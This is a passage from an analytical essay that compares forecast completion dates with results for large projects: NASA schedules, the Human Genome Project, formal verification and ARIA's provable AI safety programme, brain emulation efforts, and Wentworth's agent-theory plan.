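Since 2009 NASA has required its large projects to state their joint confidence level, the probability that they will meet both their budget and their launch date. The project team gives each task a range of possible durations and costs, and each risk a probability. Some costs, such as salaries, grow when a task runs late, while others are fixed. The team then runs a Monte Carlo simulation like those American transport planners used. If 7,000 of 10,000 runs finish both within a certain budget and by a certain date, that budget and date have a joint confidence level of 70%.

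The joint figure is stricter than separate figures for budget and date. A project with an 80% chance of meeting its budget and an 80% chance of meeting its date could have as little as a 60% chance of meeting both, if the two kinds of failure never happened together. NASA makes its public commitment at the 70% level, gives the project at least enough money for the 50% level, and keeps the difference in reserve at headquarters.

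NASA had tried probabilistic scheduling before. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA’s Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015) reports that planners in the 1960s gave each task an optimistic, a pessimistic and a most likely estimate, but that NASA dropped the method in 1967 because it didn't improve accuracy enough to justify its cost. Apollo met its deadline after that decision.

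Researchers disagree about whether the modern rule has helped. The inspector general thought it was having a positive effect, but found serious weaknesses in five of the nine projects it examined closely. Lang, Hunt and colleagues concluded in *The effect of policy changes on NASA science mission cost & schedule growth* (2018) that requiring probabilistic budgets had reduced cost and schedule growth. Prince found no improvement. Schedules grew by an average of 29.1% for 13 missions with a joint confidence level and 27.7% for 25 without one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

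These results can be reconciled because Prince measured growth from the project team's own estimate, while NASA's science managers measured it from the public commitment, which includes the reserve. The rule could make commitments more realistic without improving the teams' forecasts. Prince's first group also includes the Curiosity Mars rover, whose cost more than doubled from a plan that predated the rule. Of the other 12 missions, six stayed within their original public cost commitments, which is fewer than the intended 70%. But even if each mission had a 70% chance of staying within its commitment, six or fewer would do so about 12% of the time, so the sample is too small to show whether the rule met its target.

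Webb's 2011 plan had a joint confidence analysis too, and the telescope still launched 38 months late. The method allows for missing the schedule three times in ten, so one miss doesn't discredit it. But the analysis could only account for the risks on its list, which didn't include the use of a wrong solvent, one of the causes of the delay.

### The Human Genome Project

The American government launched the Human Genome Project in October 1990 with a plan to read human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. The genome has about three billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. Reading one then cost between $2 and $5, so the whole sequence would have cost $6–15 billion. The planners therefore put off most of the sequencing. They spent the first years mapping the chromosomes, sequencing smaller genomes such as those of yeast and the worm *C. elegans*, and developing better machines, aiming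 to cut the price to 50 cents a base.

By 1998, more than halfway through, the Human Genome Project had finished only about 6% of the human sequence. At that average rate, it would have finished in the 2120s, but the planners had expected slow early progress, and the cost of sequencing had fallen to about 50 cents per base, as intended. By late 2002 the laboratories could read 1.4 billion bases a year at less than 9 cents per base, fast enough to sequence the genome in about two years.

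In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would compete with the public project and sequence the genome in three years. The public laboratories were dividing the genome into large pieces, mapping where each belonged, and sequencing them one by one. Celera broke the whole genome into small fragments and used computers to fit them together, with help from the public project's freely available data. Within months, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and added a rough draft due in 2001, later moved up to 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000.

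Celera changed the public project's plans, but it's hard to say how much time the race saved. New automatic sequencing machines appeared at the same time, and Celera's sister company sold them to both projects. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, also increased its funding for the public project days after Venter's announcement. Part of the gain came from announcing an unfinished draft, which still had about 150,000 gaps.

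In April 2003 the public project announced that it had finished. It had read 99% of the part of the genome that contains genes, with at most one error in 10,000 bases, and had met its budget. But about 8% of the whole genome was still missing, mostly long stretches of repeated sequence that the machines of the time could not put in order. An international consortium published a complete sequence in March 2022, using machines that read much longer pieces of DNA. The cells it used had no Y chromosome, so the sequence of that chromosome followed in August 2023.

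| Completion criterion | Date | Years from start | Compared with the 15-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough draft | June 2000 | 9.7 | 5.3 years early |
| 99% of the gene-containing part | April 2003 | 12.5 | 2.5 years early |
| Every base except the Y chromosome | March 2022 | 31.5 | 16.5 years late |
| Every base including the Y chromosome | August 2023 | 32.9 | 17.9 years late |

The 2003 criterion was sensible, because the project had published it beforehand and most biologists cared far more about the genes than about the repeats. But it left out the part of the genome that nobody knew how to sequence. The first 92% of the genome took 12.5 years and the last 8% took another 19, because it required an invention rather than more of the same work.

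Politicians justified the expense by saying the project would improve medicine, which would be a stricter criterion. Francis Collins, who had led the public project, wrote in 2010 that it had not yet directly affected most people's health care. The maturation time was less than 13 years for a biologist looking for a gene, but more than 20 for most patients.

### Comparing the cases

| Feature | Apollo | Human genome | Webb | Artemis |
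|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known principle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable progress | Test flights every few months | Bases read per year | Hard to judge before final assembly | Few flights |
| Repeated units of work | Some: the landing used the sixth Saturn V | Billions of similar readings | Almost none | Few so far |
| Money | Rose eightfold in five years | Enough throughout | Too little reserve, later ample | Ample for Orion, uncertain overall |
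| Fixed criterion | Yes | Narrowed to the gene-containing part | Yes | Missions redefined |
| Result | Five months early | Early by the 2003 criterion | 14 years late | At least four years behind the 2019 date |

All four programmes started from a known principle, so that can't explain why some finished on time and others were late. It may still affect whether a programme finishes at all, and fusion researchers had a much less settled principle to work from when they made their first forecasts. More money doesn't guarantee that a programme will finish on time either. Webb slipped by another three years after its budget had grown by almost $4 billion.

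Measurable progress and repeated work seem to best explain which programmes finished on time. People get faster at work they repeat, and forecasters can extrapolate from the rate at which they do it. Genome planners could tell from the cost of sequencing each base whether they were on course long before the sequence was finished, much as falling costs now help people who plan to map brains. A team that produces a single result at the end learns how late it is only when the parts fail to fit together.

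The table has only four cases, while five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, so any feature that Apollo and the genome project share will seem to explain their success. These programmes are also famous because of how they turned out, and Kennedy chose the Moon partly because his advisers thought the United States could get there first. The Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator, had a known principle, a fixed goal and thousands of nearly identical magnets to build. But Congress cancelled it in 1993, after spending about $2 billion, because its expected cost had more than doubled. A fair test would start with every large programme approved in some past decade, including those that few people now remember.

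## Provable safety: published dates and results

Provable safety research extends formal verification, which has a much longer record. Around 1980, fully proving a useful program correct seemed about thirty years away, as fusion power did. Unlike fusion, such a proof arrived roughly on time, when Klein (2009) reported the first one for a complete general-purpose operating-system kernel, seL4. However, the seL4 researchers made the comparison with fusion after they had succeeded, so it is weak evidence that anyone forecast the date well.

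### The effort behind seL4 and CompCert

A kernel is the core of an operating system, and a fault in it can bring down everything running on it. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's code always follows its written specification, which rules out crashes and unsafe operations. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The researchers verified 7,500 lines of the C, but not the assembly code or the code that starts the machine. They wrote 200,000 lines of proof by hand for a computer to check. The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years.

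That works out at 300 verified lines per person-year. At the same rate, a million lines would take about 3,300 person-years, or 330 people working for a decade. Verifying a second kernel should be faster, because the 25 person-years included building new tools and exploratory work that the final proof didn't use. But verifying a much larger program could be slower per line, since proof effort has tended to grow faster than program size. Eight years after the kernel proof, Klein, Andronick and colleagues were still developing ways to estimate how much work a verification would need (*Provably Trustworthy Systems*, 2017).

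CompCert is a verified compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. Its proof shows that the translation never changes what the code does. In *Verifying a compiler*, Leroy (2011) put the effort so far at four person-years and 50,000 lines in Coq, a proof-checking system. CompCert now handles almost all of the C language and produces code for four families of processor. These figures measure effort and don't include a planned duration, so they can't be used to calculate a schedule ratio.

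In 2005 the computer scientists Tony Hoare and Jayadev Misra proposed a more ambitious effort, a fifteen-year international project on verified software. It would produce a theory of program correctness, a set of tools, and a collection of verified programs large enough to convince sceptics. The project remained a loose network of research groups with their own funding. In its first trial, several teams successfully verified the design of Mondex, an electronic purse on a smart card. By 2020 researchers had much better tools and some impressive verified programs, including seL4 and CompCert, though both of those came from separately funded projects. The project had largely shown that verification was possible, but ordinary programmers still didn't prove their software correct.

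### The Open Agency Architecture

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which Dalrymple published as davidad in late 2022, proposed extending such proofs from programs to the effects of AI on the world. AI systems would help people write a mathematical model of the world and a list of conditions that any plan must meet. Before anyone deployed an AI system, a computer would have to prove that the system's behaviour met those conditions in the model.

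*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, published in April 2023, includes a roadmap in an appendix that Dalrymple largely wrote. Kolly and Segerie published the paper, and one of them reviewed progress on the roadmap about two years later.

| Stage | Date in the roadmap | Planned result | Reviewer's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third quarter of 2023 | Early research and proofs of concept | Mostly not done |
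| 2 | Fourth quarter of 2023 | First projects inside AI companies | No longer needed |
| 3 | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | Formal agreement by AI companies to invest more | Almost reached |
| 4 | By 2029 | International consortium to build the system | Not yet due |

The roadmap described what would happen if everything went as fast as possible. Only 11% of the Waterloo students met their own best-case forecasts. The roadmap also gave no completion date for the system, because 2029 was the date by which the consortium that would build it should exist.

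The reviewer thought the institutional work was on track but the technical work was not. ARIA had hired Dalrymple and given him a large budget, so he had skipped the stage of persuading companies to start small projects. The reviewer thought that this budget and a joint paper with well-known researchers nearly completed stage 3. That seems generous, since neither is an agreement among AI companies.

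In stage 1, mathematicians were still working on a common language for world models. Language models could more or less write models in PRISM, an existing language, but mainly because language models in general had improved. Nobody had built the planned toy version of the method, an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario". Infra-Bayesianism represents uncertainty as a set of probability distributions and judges a plan by the worst of them. The reviewer called the lack of prototypes the main obstacle to recommending this kind of research to policymakers.

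Dalrymple's list had included a small example from the beginning. A commenter on his 2022 post argued that if the method worked, a minimal case should show it, and reported that Dalrymple agreed. But the goal was never clear enough for an observer to tell when that project was finished. One reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year couldn't tell what the Super Mario version would be, and said that Vanessa Kosoy, who helped invent the theory, couldn't guess either.

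### Why ARIA's argument needed a short programme

In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple thought people expected the safe route to take 30 years, and that a successful programme would lower their estimate to 13. He put the true length after a success at 10 years, with 20% of the profit of unconstrained AI along the way. So he expected outsiders to remain too pessimistic even after a success, whereas forecasts for the projects covered so far were usually too optimistic. He did not break the ten years down into tasks or compare them with past projects.

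The length matters because developers who take the safe route give up most of their profit until it ends. Dalrymple discounts later profit by 5.33% a year, the American central bank's interest rate when he was writing. If the route takes T years and earns a share s of normal profit in the meantime, its value as a fraction of unconstrained AI's is

d + (1 − d) × s, where d = 1.0533^(−T)

He also assumes roughly even odds that unconstrained AI ends in an accident that destroys all the value. A developer who breaks the agreement and wins the race can therefore expect about half the full value, so cooperation has to be worth more than that. The last row below adds a 20% delay, the median for railways.

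| Case | Years | Profit along the way | Value of the safe route | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% | Developers don't want an agreement |
| Perceived after success | 13 | 6% | 54% | Cooperation is rational |
| Actual after success | 10 | 20% | 68% | Cooperation is rational |
| 13-year route, 20% late | 15.6 | 6% | 48% | Developers want an agreement but gain by breaking it |

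Cooperation stops being rational at about 14 years in Dalrymple's figure, so if developers expected 13 years, expecting a further delay of only a year or two would make the agreement fail. The ten-year case leaves more room for delay. The model is simple, and a different accident probability would move the boundary, but this kind of argument needs a P80 at least as much as a best estimate.

### Why critics expect the work to take longer

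Dalrymple thought the world model would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Kolly and Segerie list reasons for doubt. The model might need a large part of human knowledge, much of which is not in a form that a computer can use. No computer can simulate even a room molecule by molecule, so the model would need separate but compatible theories at different scales. Kosoy also says that only three people fully understand infra-Bayesianism, which would make it hard to staff an international project.

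Dalrymple replies that the model can leave out a great deal. For example, an AI system that has to avoid interfering with physics experiments doesn't need a theory of advanced physics. AI could also do most of the reading, which Kolly and Segerie estimate at two million papers, only a handful of them crucial. Another reviewer of their post still found the comparison with the collider very implausible, and doubted that the method could prove even a robot factory safe. The reviewer wanted small prototypes that tested the most doubtful assumptions first, and expected them to fail. An early prototype would help both sides, because success or failure would improve the estimate of how long the rest would take.

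The 2024 thesis partly avoids the problem by choosing easier applications. Dalrymple looked for systems, such as electricity grids, that scientists already understand and can measure, and that are difficult mainly because they have many parts. That should bring a first demonstration closer, but it doesn't help much in estimating how long it would take to model a whole economy.

The specification is also hard to write, because people struggle to judge formal statements of even a few hundred lines, and a full description of what humans want would be far longer. Dalrymple answered that a specification only has to rule out the worst outcomes. Kolly and Segerie give his example that you can protect hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. Dalrymple also pointed out that at least three people had reviewed each of the billions of lines of Google's code. This is good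 evidence that people can check a very large formal text if they divide up the work, but weaker evidence that they would catch a missing safety condition, because Google can correct a mistake after release. Governments, companies and the public would also have to agree on the conditions, and nobody has a schedule for those negotiations.

The best methods for proving properties of neural networks could handle about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, according to Kolly and Segerie. But proofs about AI systems that learn to act still covered only simple environments. A proof that small changes to an image don't change a network's answer concerns only the network, whereas a proof of physical safety also has to cover everything the network controls.

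Ammann hopes to avoid this problem with certificates, compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. To prove that a pendulum will come to rest, for example, you can show that friction keeps draining its energy, without calculating each swing. AI would search for the certificate and a small trusted program would check it. The check makes errors by the AI less dangerous, but it doesn't guarantee that a certificate exists or that the search will be short.

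### ARIA changes course

The programme began in mid-2024 and now has a budget of £59 million. ARIA had planned to run the main phase of its machine-learning work from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, and had offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months to work on their proposals. In a November 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said that shortly before applications closed, he had thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of them. Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead.

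Dalrymple had wanted the programme's applications to show companies a safer way to offer AI than a general chatbot, partly on the assumption that developers might not release high-risk models openly. ARIA then concluded that AI progress had proved this assumption false, and dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids. In the following months, Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

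In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann kept the end date of 2027 but made cybersecurity the first application. She also judged that countries had become less likely to agree in time to use "gatekeepers", systems that let an AI act only within proven limits. Such an agreement had been the purpose of the original argument about 13 years. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers can't easily break.

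Ammann opened a call for cybersecurity projects on 20 May. ARIA has set aside £20 million for it and expects to fund three to six teams, at about £2.5–3.5 million each, to build verified security software. The teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team will attack their software. ARIA reviews new applications every quarter and has said it will announce the first-round teams in the coming months.

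ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended result of the theoretical work as a dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and proofs. At least seven of the theory projects had closed by September 2026, while others were still running.

### Scoring a changed goal

Anyone comparing these dates with the results has to decide whether to count successes from outside the programme. General AI models may deliver a capability the programme had planned to build. That wouldn't count as the programme finishing its work, but people who needed the capability would have it.

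| Goal | Original date | Did the programme achieve it? | Did anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models that write PRISM models | Third quarter of 2023 | No | More or less, through general progress |
| Common language for world models | Third quarter of 2023 | Still in progress in May 2026 | No |
| Specialised machine learning | End of 2027 | Cancelled | ARIA expects general models to provide much of it |
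| AI that runs a physical system better, with a safety guarantee | End of 2027 | Main funding round dropped | Not yet due |
| International consortium | 2029 | Not yet due | Not yet due |

The roadmap allowed a little over five months from its publication for the common language. The work was still unfinished 37 months after publication, so its schedule ratio is at least 7. This ratio is a poor guide to the whole programme, because the roadmap assumed the fastest possible progress and a given delay produces a higher ratio when the planned time is short. The target may also have been only a first version of the theory.

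The cancelled work is harder to score. Leaving it out of a reference class makes research programmes look more reliable than they are, just as leaving out the abandoned projects made the infusion-pump team's P80 look better. A forecaster estimating whether a team will complete its plan should record the work as unfinished and give the reason. If the question is when a capability will exist, the forecaster should count its arrival from any source, but only once it has arrived. ARIA's expectation in 2025 that general models would soon have the capability is another forecast, so it doesn't count as an arrival.

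Faster AI progress also brought the plan's tools closer, but left less time for the agreement that the tools were supposed to make possible. A single schedule ratio for the programme would hide these opposite effects. Dalrymple's 2024 dates would have been easier to judge if he had also stated how quickly he expected general AI models to improve.

ARIA was open about the change, keeping the old thesis available and naming an assumption that had failed. Helion, by contrast, changed the aim of its fusion machine and described the old term as poorly defined. Even so, a result in cybersecurity would not count as fulfilling ARIA's 2024 plan. The new goal is easier in that the DARPA programme had already put verified software on real machines, but harder in that Ammann wants much larger systems.

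Ammann's definition of success, "credible proof points" by the end of 2027, is also open to interpretation. She plans to keep revising what counts as ambitious as AI improves, which is sensible for a funder, but a forecaster needs a fixed criterion. A forecaster could base one on the cybersecurity call: by 31 December 2027, an organisation outside the programme is using security software built by a funded team, with computer-checked proofs of its main security properties, and the attacking team has failed to break those properties.

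## Brain emulation: published dates and results

Before he wrote his roadmap for provable safety, Dalrymple worked on brain emulation. As a graduate student at MIT in 2011, he expected to finish a working computer model of a worm's nervous system within three years. Fifteen years later, nobody has built one that behaves and learns like the worm. Most forecasts for human brains are for much later dates, few of which have passed.

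### What an emulation needs

A brain emulation has to behave like the original brain through the same internal processes. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out. Building an emulation requires recording the brain's activity, mapping its connections, and modelling how its neurons compute and change.

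Researchers have to record neural activity while the animal is alive. They often genetically alter its neurons to glow when they fire, then film them through a microscope. Filming can cover up to a million neurons but is too slow to catch many individual signals. Electrodes are fast enough but record only hundreds or thousands of cells.

Researchers map a brain after the animal has died. They cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading.

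Modellers then represent each neuron by equations with adjustable numbers, such as the strength of each connection, and tune these numbers until the model's activity matches the recordings. A model that learns also needs rules for how the numbers change with experience. A wiring map doesn't supply these numbers or rules. Dalrymple compared it to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed.

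### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom based their dates on computing power. They estimated how many calculations per second it would take to emulate a human brain at each level of detail, then extrapolated computer prices to find when $1 million would buy a computer that fast.

| Level of detail | Calculations per second | Optimistic date | Cautious date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple firing neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
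| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemistry within each neuron | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

The optimistic dates assume that computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years, and the cautious ones assume every 6.4 years. A $1 billion project could buy a thousand times as much computing power as a $1 million one, or three tenfold steps, so it could start 11 or 19 years earlier. At the middle level of detail, it could start in 2022 or 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that, if this level is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades before that.

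Those main dates are still in the future, but the optimistic date for simple neurons has passed. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons, but they needed 14,000 graphics chips, far more than $1 million would buy, and the simulation ran at 1/120th of real-time speed. The cautious date of 2042 could still be right.

But computing has mattered less than the roadmap suggested. Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and money for scanning facilities were most likely to hold the field back. The project summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier. Sandberg and Bostrom did list whether scans could show how neurons work as a main uncertainty. But they saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation in 2008, and nobody has completed one.

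Six years later, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) added the stages that the roadmap's dates had left out. The model drew random dates for sufficient computing, scanning and neuroscience, and took the latest of the three as the date of emulation. Across 100,000 runs, the median date was 2064, half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and 2.4% came before 2040.

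These figures leave out the 20% of runs in which computers never became powerful enough. Including them moves the P50 to about 2071 and the P80 to the slowest successful run. With a different set of computer prices, 51% of runs failed, so there was no P50. Sandberg described the inputs as largely guesses. The neuroscience was the hardest to put a date on, because a suitable reference class "will become apparent too late to be useful".

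### Markram's ten years

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he could simulate the human brain within ten years. Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* (2019) noted on the tenth anniversary that he had not done so.

By then Markram had founded the Human Brain Project, which won European funding in 2013. He said it could simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Four years after the talk, his estimate was still ten years. A bold date may have helped the application, since the European Union chose only two such programmes that year, but that doesn't show that Markram doubted the date.

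The project ended in September 2023 without producing the simulation. Helmholtz's *Human Brain Project celebrates successful completion* (2023) says 155 institutions in 19 countries took part. The project's lasting product is EBRAINS, a set of shared databases and computing tools for brain research. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* concludes that the project significantly advanced neuroscience, while Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* describes its "notorious failures". Both can be right, because EBRAINS is useful to neuroscientists but isn't what Markram had promised.

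The project received €607 million of the €1 billion it had expected. The shortfall can't explain much of the failure, because recording the activity of every cell in a human brain was impossible at any price, and still is. Measured from the 2009 talk, Markram's schedule ratio is at least 1.7 and still rising.

### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* seemed the obvious place to start emulating brains, because it has few neurons and scientists had already mapped its wiring. In 2011 the programmer Jeff Kaufman reviewed attempts to simulate it and found that several groups had tried for a while and then stopped. He concluded that emulating a human brain was probably hundreds of years away.

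Two people replied on the forum LessWrong that they were working on the problem. Stephen Larson was helping to start OpenWorm, an open-source project to simulate the whole worm. Dalrymple planned to stimulate individual neurons with light in living worms, thousands of times, and record how the other neurons responded. The 2021 review *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* reproduces his forecasts. He expected to finish in two to three years and wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. When another reader asked for probabilities, he gave a 76% chance of a complete functional simulation by June 2014 and a 99.8% chance by the start of 2020.

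Both 2014 and 2020 passed without a successful emulation. Dalrymple had put the chance of success by 2014 at 76%, which left about a one in four chance of missing that date. But he had put the chance by 2020 at 99.8%, and an event with that probability should fail to happen only once in 500 times. Together, the two figures imply that if he missed 2014, he would still have a better than 99% chance of success by 2020. He therefore treated a failure by 2014 as almost no evidence that the problem was hard.

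Other readers warned Dalrymple about the planning fallacy at the time. He agreed that he was probably committing it, and said that knowing about it didn't make it go away. One reader ignored the details of the plan, considered how doctoral students usually fare, and gave a 90% chance that nobody would emulate the worm by 2015, and nobody did.

Dalrymple left the project in 2012. He later said that he wouldn't have had to cancel it when he did if he'd had $1 million, but his original forecast didn't include that condition. More money might not have been enough, because the tools were immature. Brighter activity sensors appeared between 2013 and 2015, and microscopes fast enough to film a whole worm brain arrived around the same time. In 2023 another group ran an experiment close to his, measuring how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often took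 different routes from those the wiring diagram predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections.

Larson estimated in 2015 that OpenWorm had come 20 to 30% of the way to its goal in about four years. At that pace it would have finished between 2024 and 2031, but Asterisk reported in 2025 that the project had made little substantial progress in ten years because it lacked data.

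Schons objects to treating the worm as a test of the whole field. The worm is hard to film because its head swings almost twice its own width every second and its body twists into shapes that software can't follow. A fish larva with hundreds of times as many neurons is easier to record. This is a good reason not to expect animals' brains to be emulated in order of size. But the 2023 experiment found that wiring alone did not predict where the worm's signals went, and holding the worm still doesn't solve that problem.

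### Where the work stands

The table draws on Zanichelli and colleagues, Schons and the Allen Institute, an American research organisation.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Activity recorded at once | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons | Crawls in zigzags and reacts to simple stimuli |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain | Reproduces some eye and swimming responses |
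| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Predicts activity during feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1% of the neurons | Parts of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples, in patients | All the neurons, with guessed wiring |

Most of the recordings last minutes or hours, often with the animal's head clamped in place, so the percentages make them look better than they are. Given artificial sugar signals in its taste neurons, the fly model correctly predicted which other neurons would fire, but this required silencing most of the brain. The model also can't fly or learn.

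The best single dataset comes from a zebrafish larva. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in the larva and then scanned its brain, so modellers can compare its wiring with its activity. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to finish the wiring map in 2026.

### The price of a map

Mapping has become much cheaper, but has a long way to go before anyone can afford a mammal's brain.

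| Map | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | About $16,500 |
| Fly and zebrafish, recent | About $100 |
| Mouse, proofreading alone | $100–300 (Wellcome Trust, 2023) or about $1,000 (Schons) |
| Mouse, for a whole map to cost $1 billion | $10 |
| Human, for a whole map to cost $1 billion | $0.01 |

Since the first worm map, the price has fallen about tenfold every 18 years. At that pace it would reach $10 in the early 2040s and one cent in the 2090s. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects about $1 by 2030, a hundredfold drop in five years. That is much faster than the long-run trend, so the projection depends on new methods working at scale.

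The most important of these is automatic proofreading. The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Google has since released a tool that reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If it does as well on a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost roughly $90–260 million, bringing the total to $290–560 million.

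Schons thinks a mouse map is now possible in about five years for $100 million. That would also require cheaper imaging, perhaps by swelling the tissue to twenty times its size so that the connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes. Elsewhere, the same essay puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions, which fits the arithmetic better. A programme at the American National Institutes of Health aims to have scanned a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, which will provide an early check.

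Schons estimates that the first map of a human brain would cost about $100 billion, a thousand times the mouse figure. The essay budgets only tens of billions for the first human emulation, so its budget depends on prices falling further.

### Current estimates

| Forecast | Fly or zebrafish | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | No obstacle to an attempt | One to two decades before a human | Possible before 2050 |
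| Sandberg, 2014 | Not given | Not given | Median 2064, middle half 2053–2080 |
| Schons, 2026 | 3–8 years | 2030s, perhaps 10 years later | Late 2040s, perhaps 20–50 years later |
| Allen Institute, May 2026 | 3–8 years | Not given | A few decades |

The two forecasts from 2026 should count as one opinion, because the Allen Institute was reporting on the work of Zanichelli and colleagues. Schons led that project, and one of the institute's scientists was a co-author. Schons bases the forecast on dozens of conversations with experts and on guesses from technological trends.

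Schons's error bars extend only towards later dates. With a central date of 2048, human emulation is 22 years away, and the possible delay would give a schedule ratio of 1.9 to 3.3. The same calculation for the mouse, with a central date of 2035, gives about 2.1. These ratios are well above those of typical railways or bridges, and closer to the 3.9 of the National Ignition Facility's search for ignition.

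The human estimate is rightly much less certain than the fly estimate, because a fly emulation mostly needs better versions of existing methods, while a human one also needs a discovery. Light penetrates only about three quarters of a millimetre into brain tissue, so microscopes can film the whole brain of a fly or a fish larva but not of a mouse. For larger brains, modellers would have to work out what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, which nobody has shown to be possible.

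### How the criterion changes the date

The worm shows how much depends on what people count as an emulation.

| Completion criterion for the worm | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicts neural activity for about 20 seconds | Reached in 2024 |
| Crawls and senses in a simulated body | Basic version reached in 2024 |
| Learns as a living worm does | Not reached |
| Reproduces what a particular worm had learned | Not reached |

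The 20-second prediction came from neural networks trained on recordings of 284 worms. These networks extrapolate patterns of activity without reproducing the mechanism behind them, so they aren't emulations by the strict definition.

Learning is harder to emulate because a living worm learns by changing the strength of the connections between its neurons, for example when it comes to associate a temperature with food. In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014), Kaufman pointed out that existing simulations kept those strengths fixed, and proposed a test. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond differently to the same signal, then scan both groups. If each simulated worm responded as its original had learned to, and could itself be trained, the emulation would have captured an individual. An observer could check the result without understanding any neuroscience, which makes this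 a better criterion than most in the field.

If simulating a human brain only means running a model with 86 billion neurons, the Fudan team did it in 2024, and the schedule ratio for Markram's ten-year forecast is about 1.5. But the team guessed the wiring from a scan of one researcher's head, gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of connections, and ran the model for about five minutes of simulated time.

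Under Schons's stricter standard, an emulation must include connections that change with experience. Yet the $100 million project behind the three-to-eight-year estimate would still be investigating how those changes work. The credibility of the 2029 to 2034 date promised for a fly therefore depends on whether the emulated fly must be able to learn. If it only has to produce a few seconds of realistic activity with fixed connections, the date is believable, because models of feeding and grooming already come close. A fly that learns would need data from before, during and after learning, but even the longest recordings so far cover less than a hundredth of an animal's life.

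## Agent theory: published dates and results

Agent theorists have no measure of progress comparable to brain mappers' neuron counts and cost per neuron, and few of them have published completion dates. The fullest record comes from John Wentworth, who wrote *The Plan* in December 2021 and has reported on it every year since.

### Wentworth's eight years

Wentworth mainly studies natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds looking at the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts. The 2025 update to *The Plan* illustrates this with gas in a box. Collisions between molecules magnify any uncertainty about their speeds, so after a short time only the gas's energy, its volume and the number of molecules help predict what it will do. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to describe the gas with those three numbers. If something similar holds for everyday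 concepts such as trees and people, researchers could learn to find such concepts inside an AI system, pick one that describes what they want, and make it the system's goal.

In 2021 Wentworth gave his research plan better than even odds of working before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expected in roughly 10 to 15 years. In the 2022 update to *The Plan*, he disclosed a shorter private estimate of eight years for the work: about three for the core theory and five for crossing the theory-practice gap, with some overlap.

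| Forecast from 2021 | Due | What Wentworth later reported |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions in simulations | Mid-2022 | Not done by the end of 2022 |
| Core theory | Late 2024 | Still looking for the next step in December 2025 |
| A shared roadmap and tools for the whole field | About late 2026 | Slightly ahead in 2022, hope largely abandoned in 2024 |
| Whole plan | Late 2029 | Not yet due |
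| Success before AGI | No fixed date | Above 50% in 2021, slightly higher in 2022, below 50% in 2024 |

As of the last report, the core theory had taken four years instead of the planned three, so its schedule ratio is at least 1.3. That is no worse than the average for road and railway projects, but the harder stage has barely begun.

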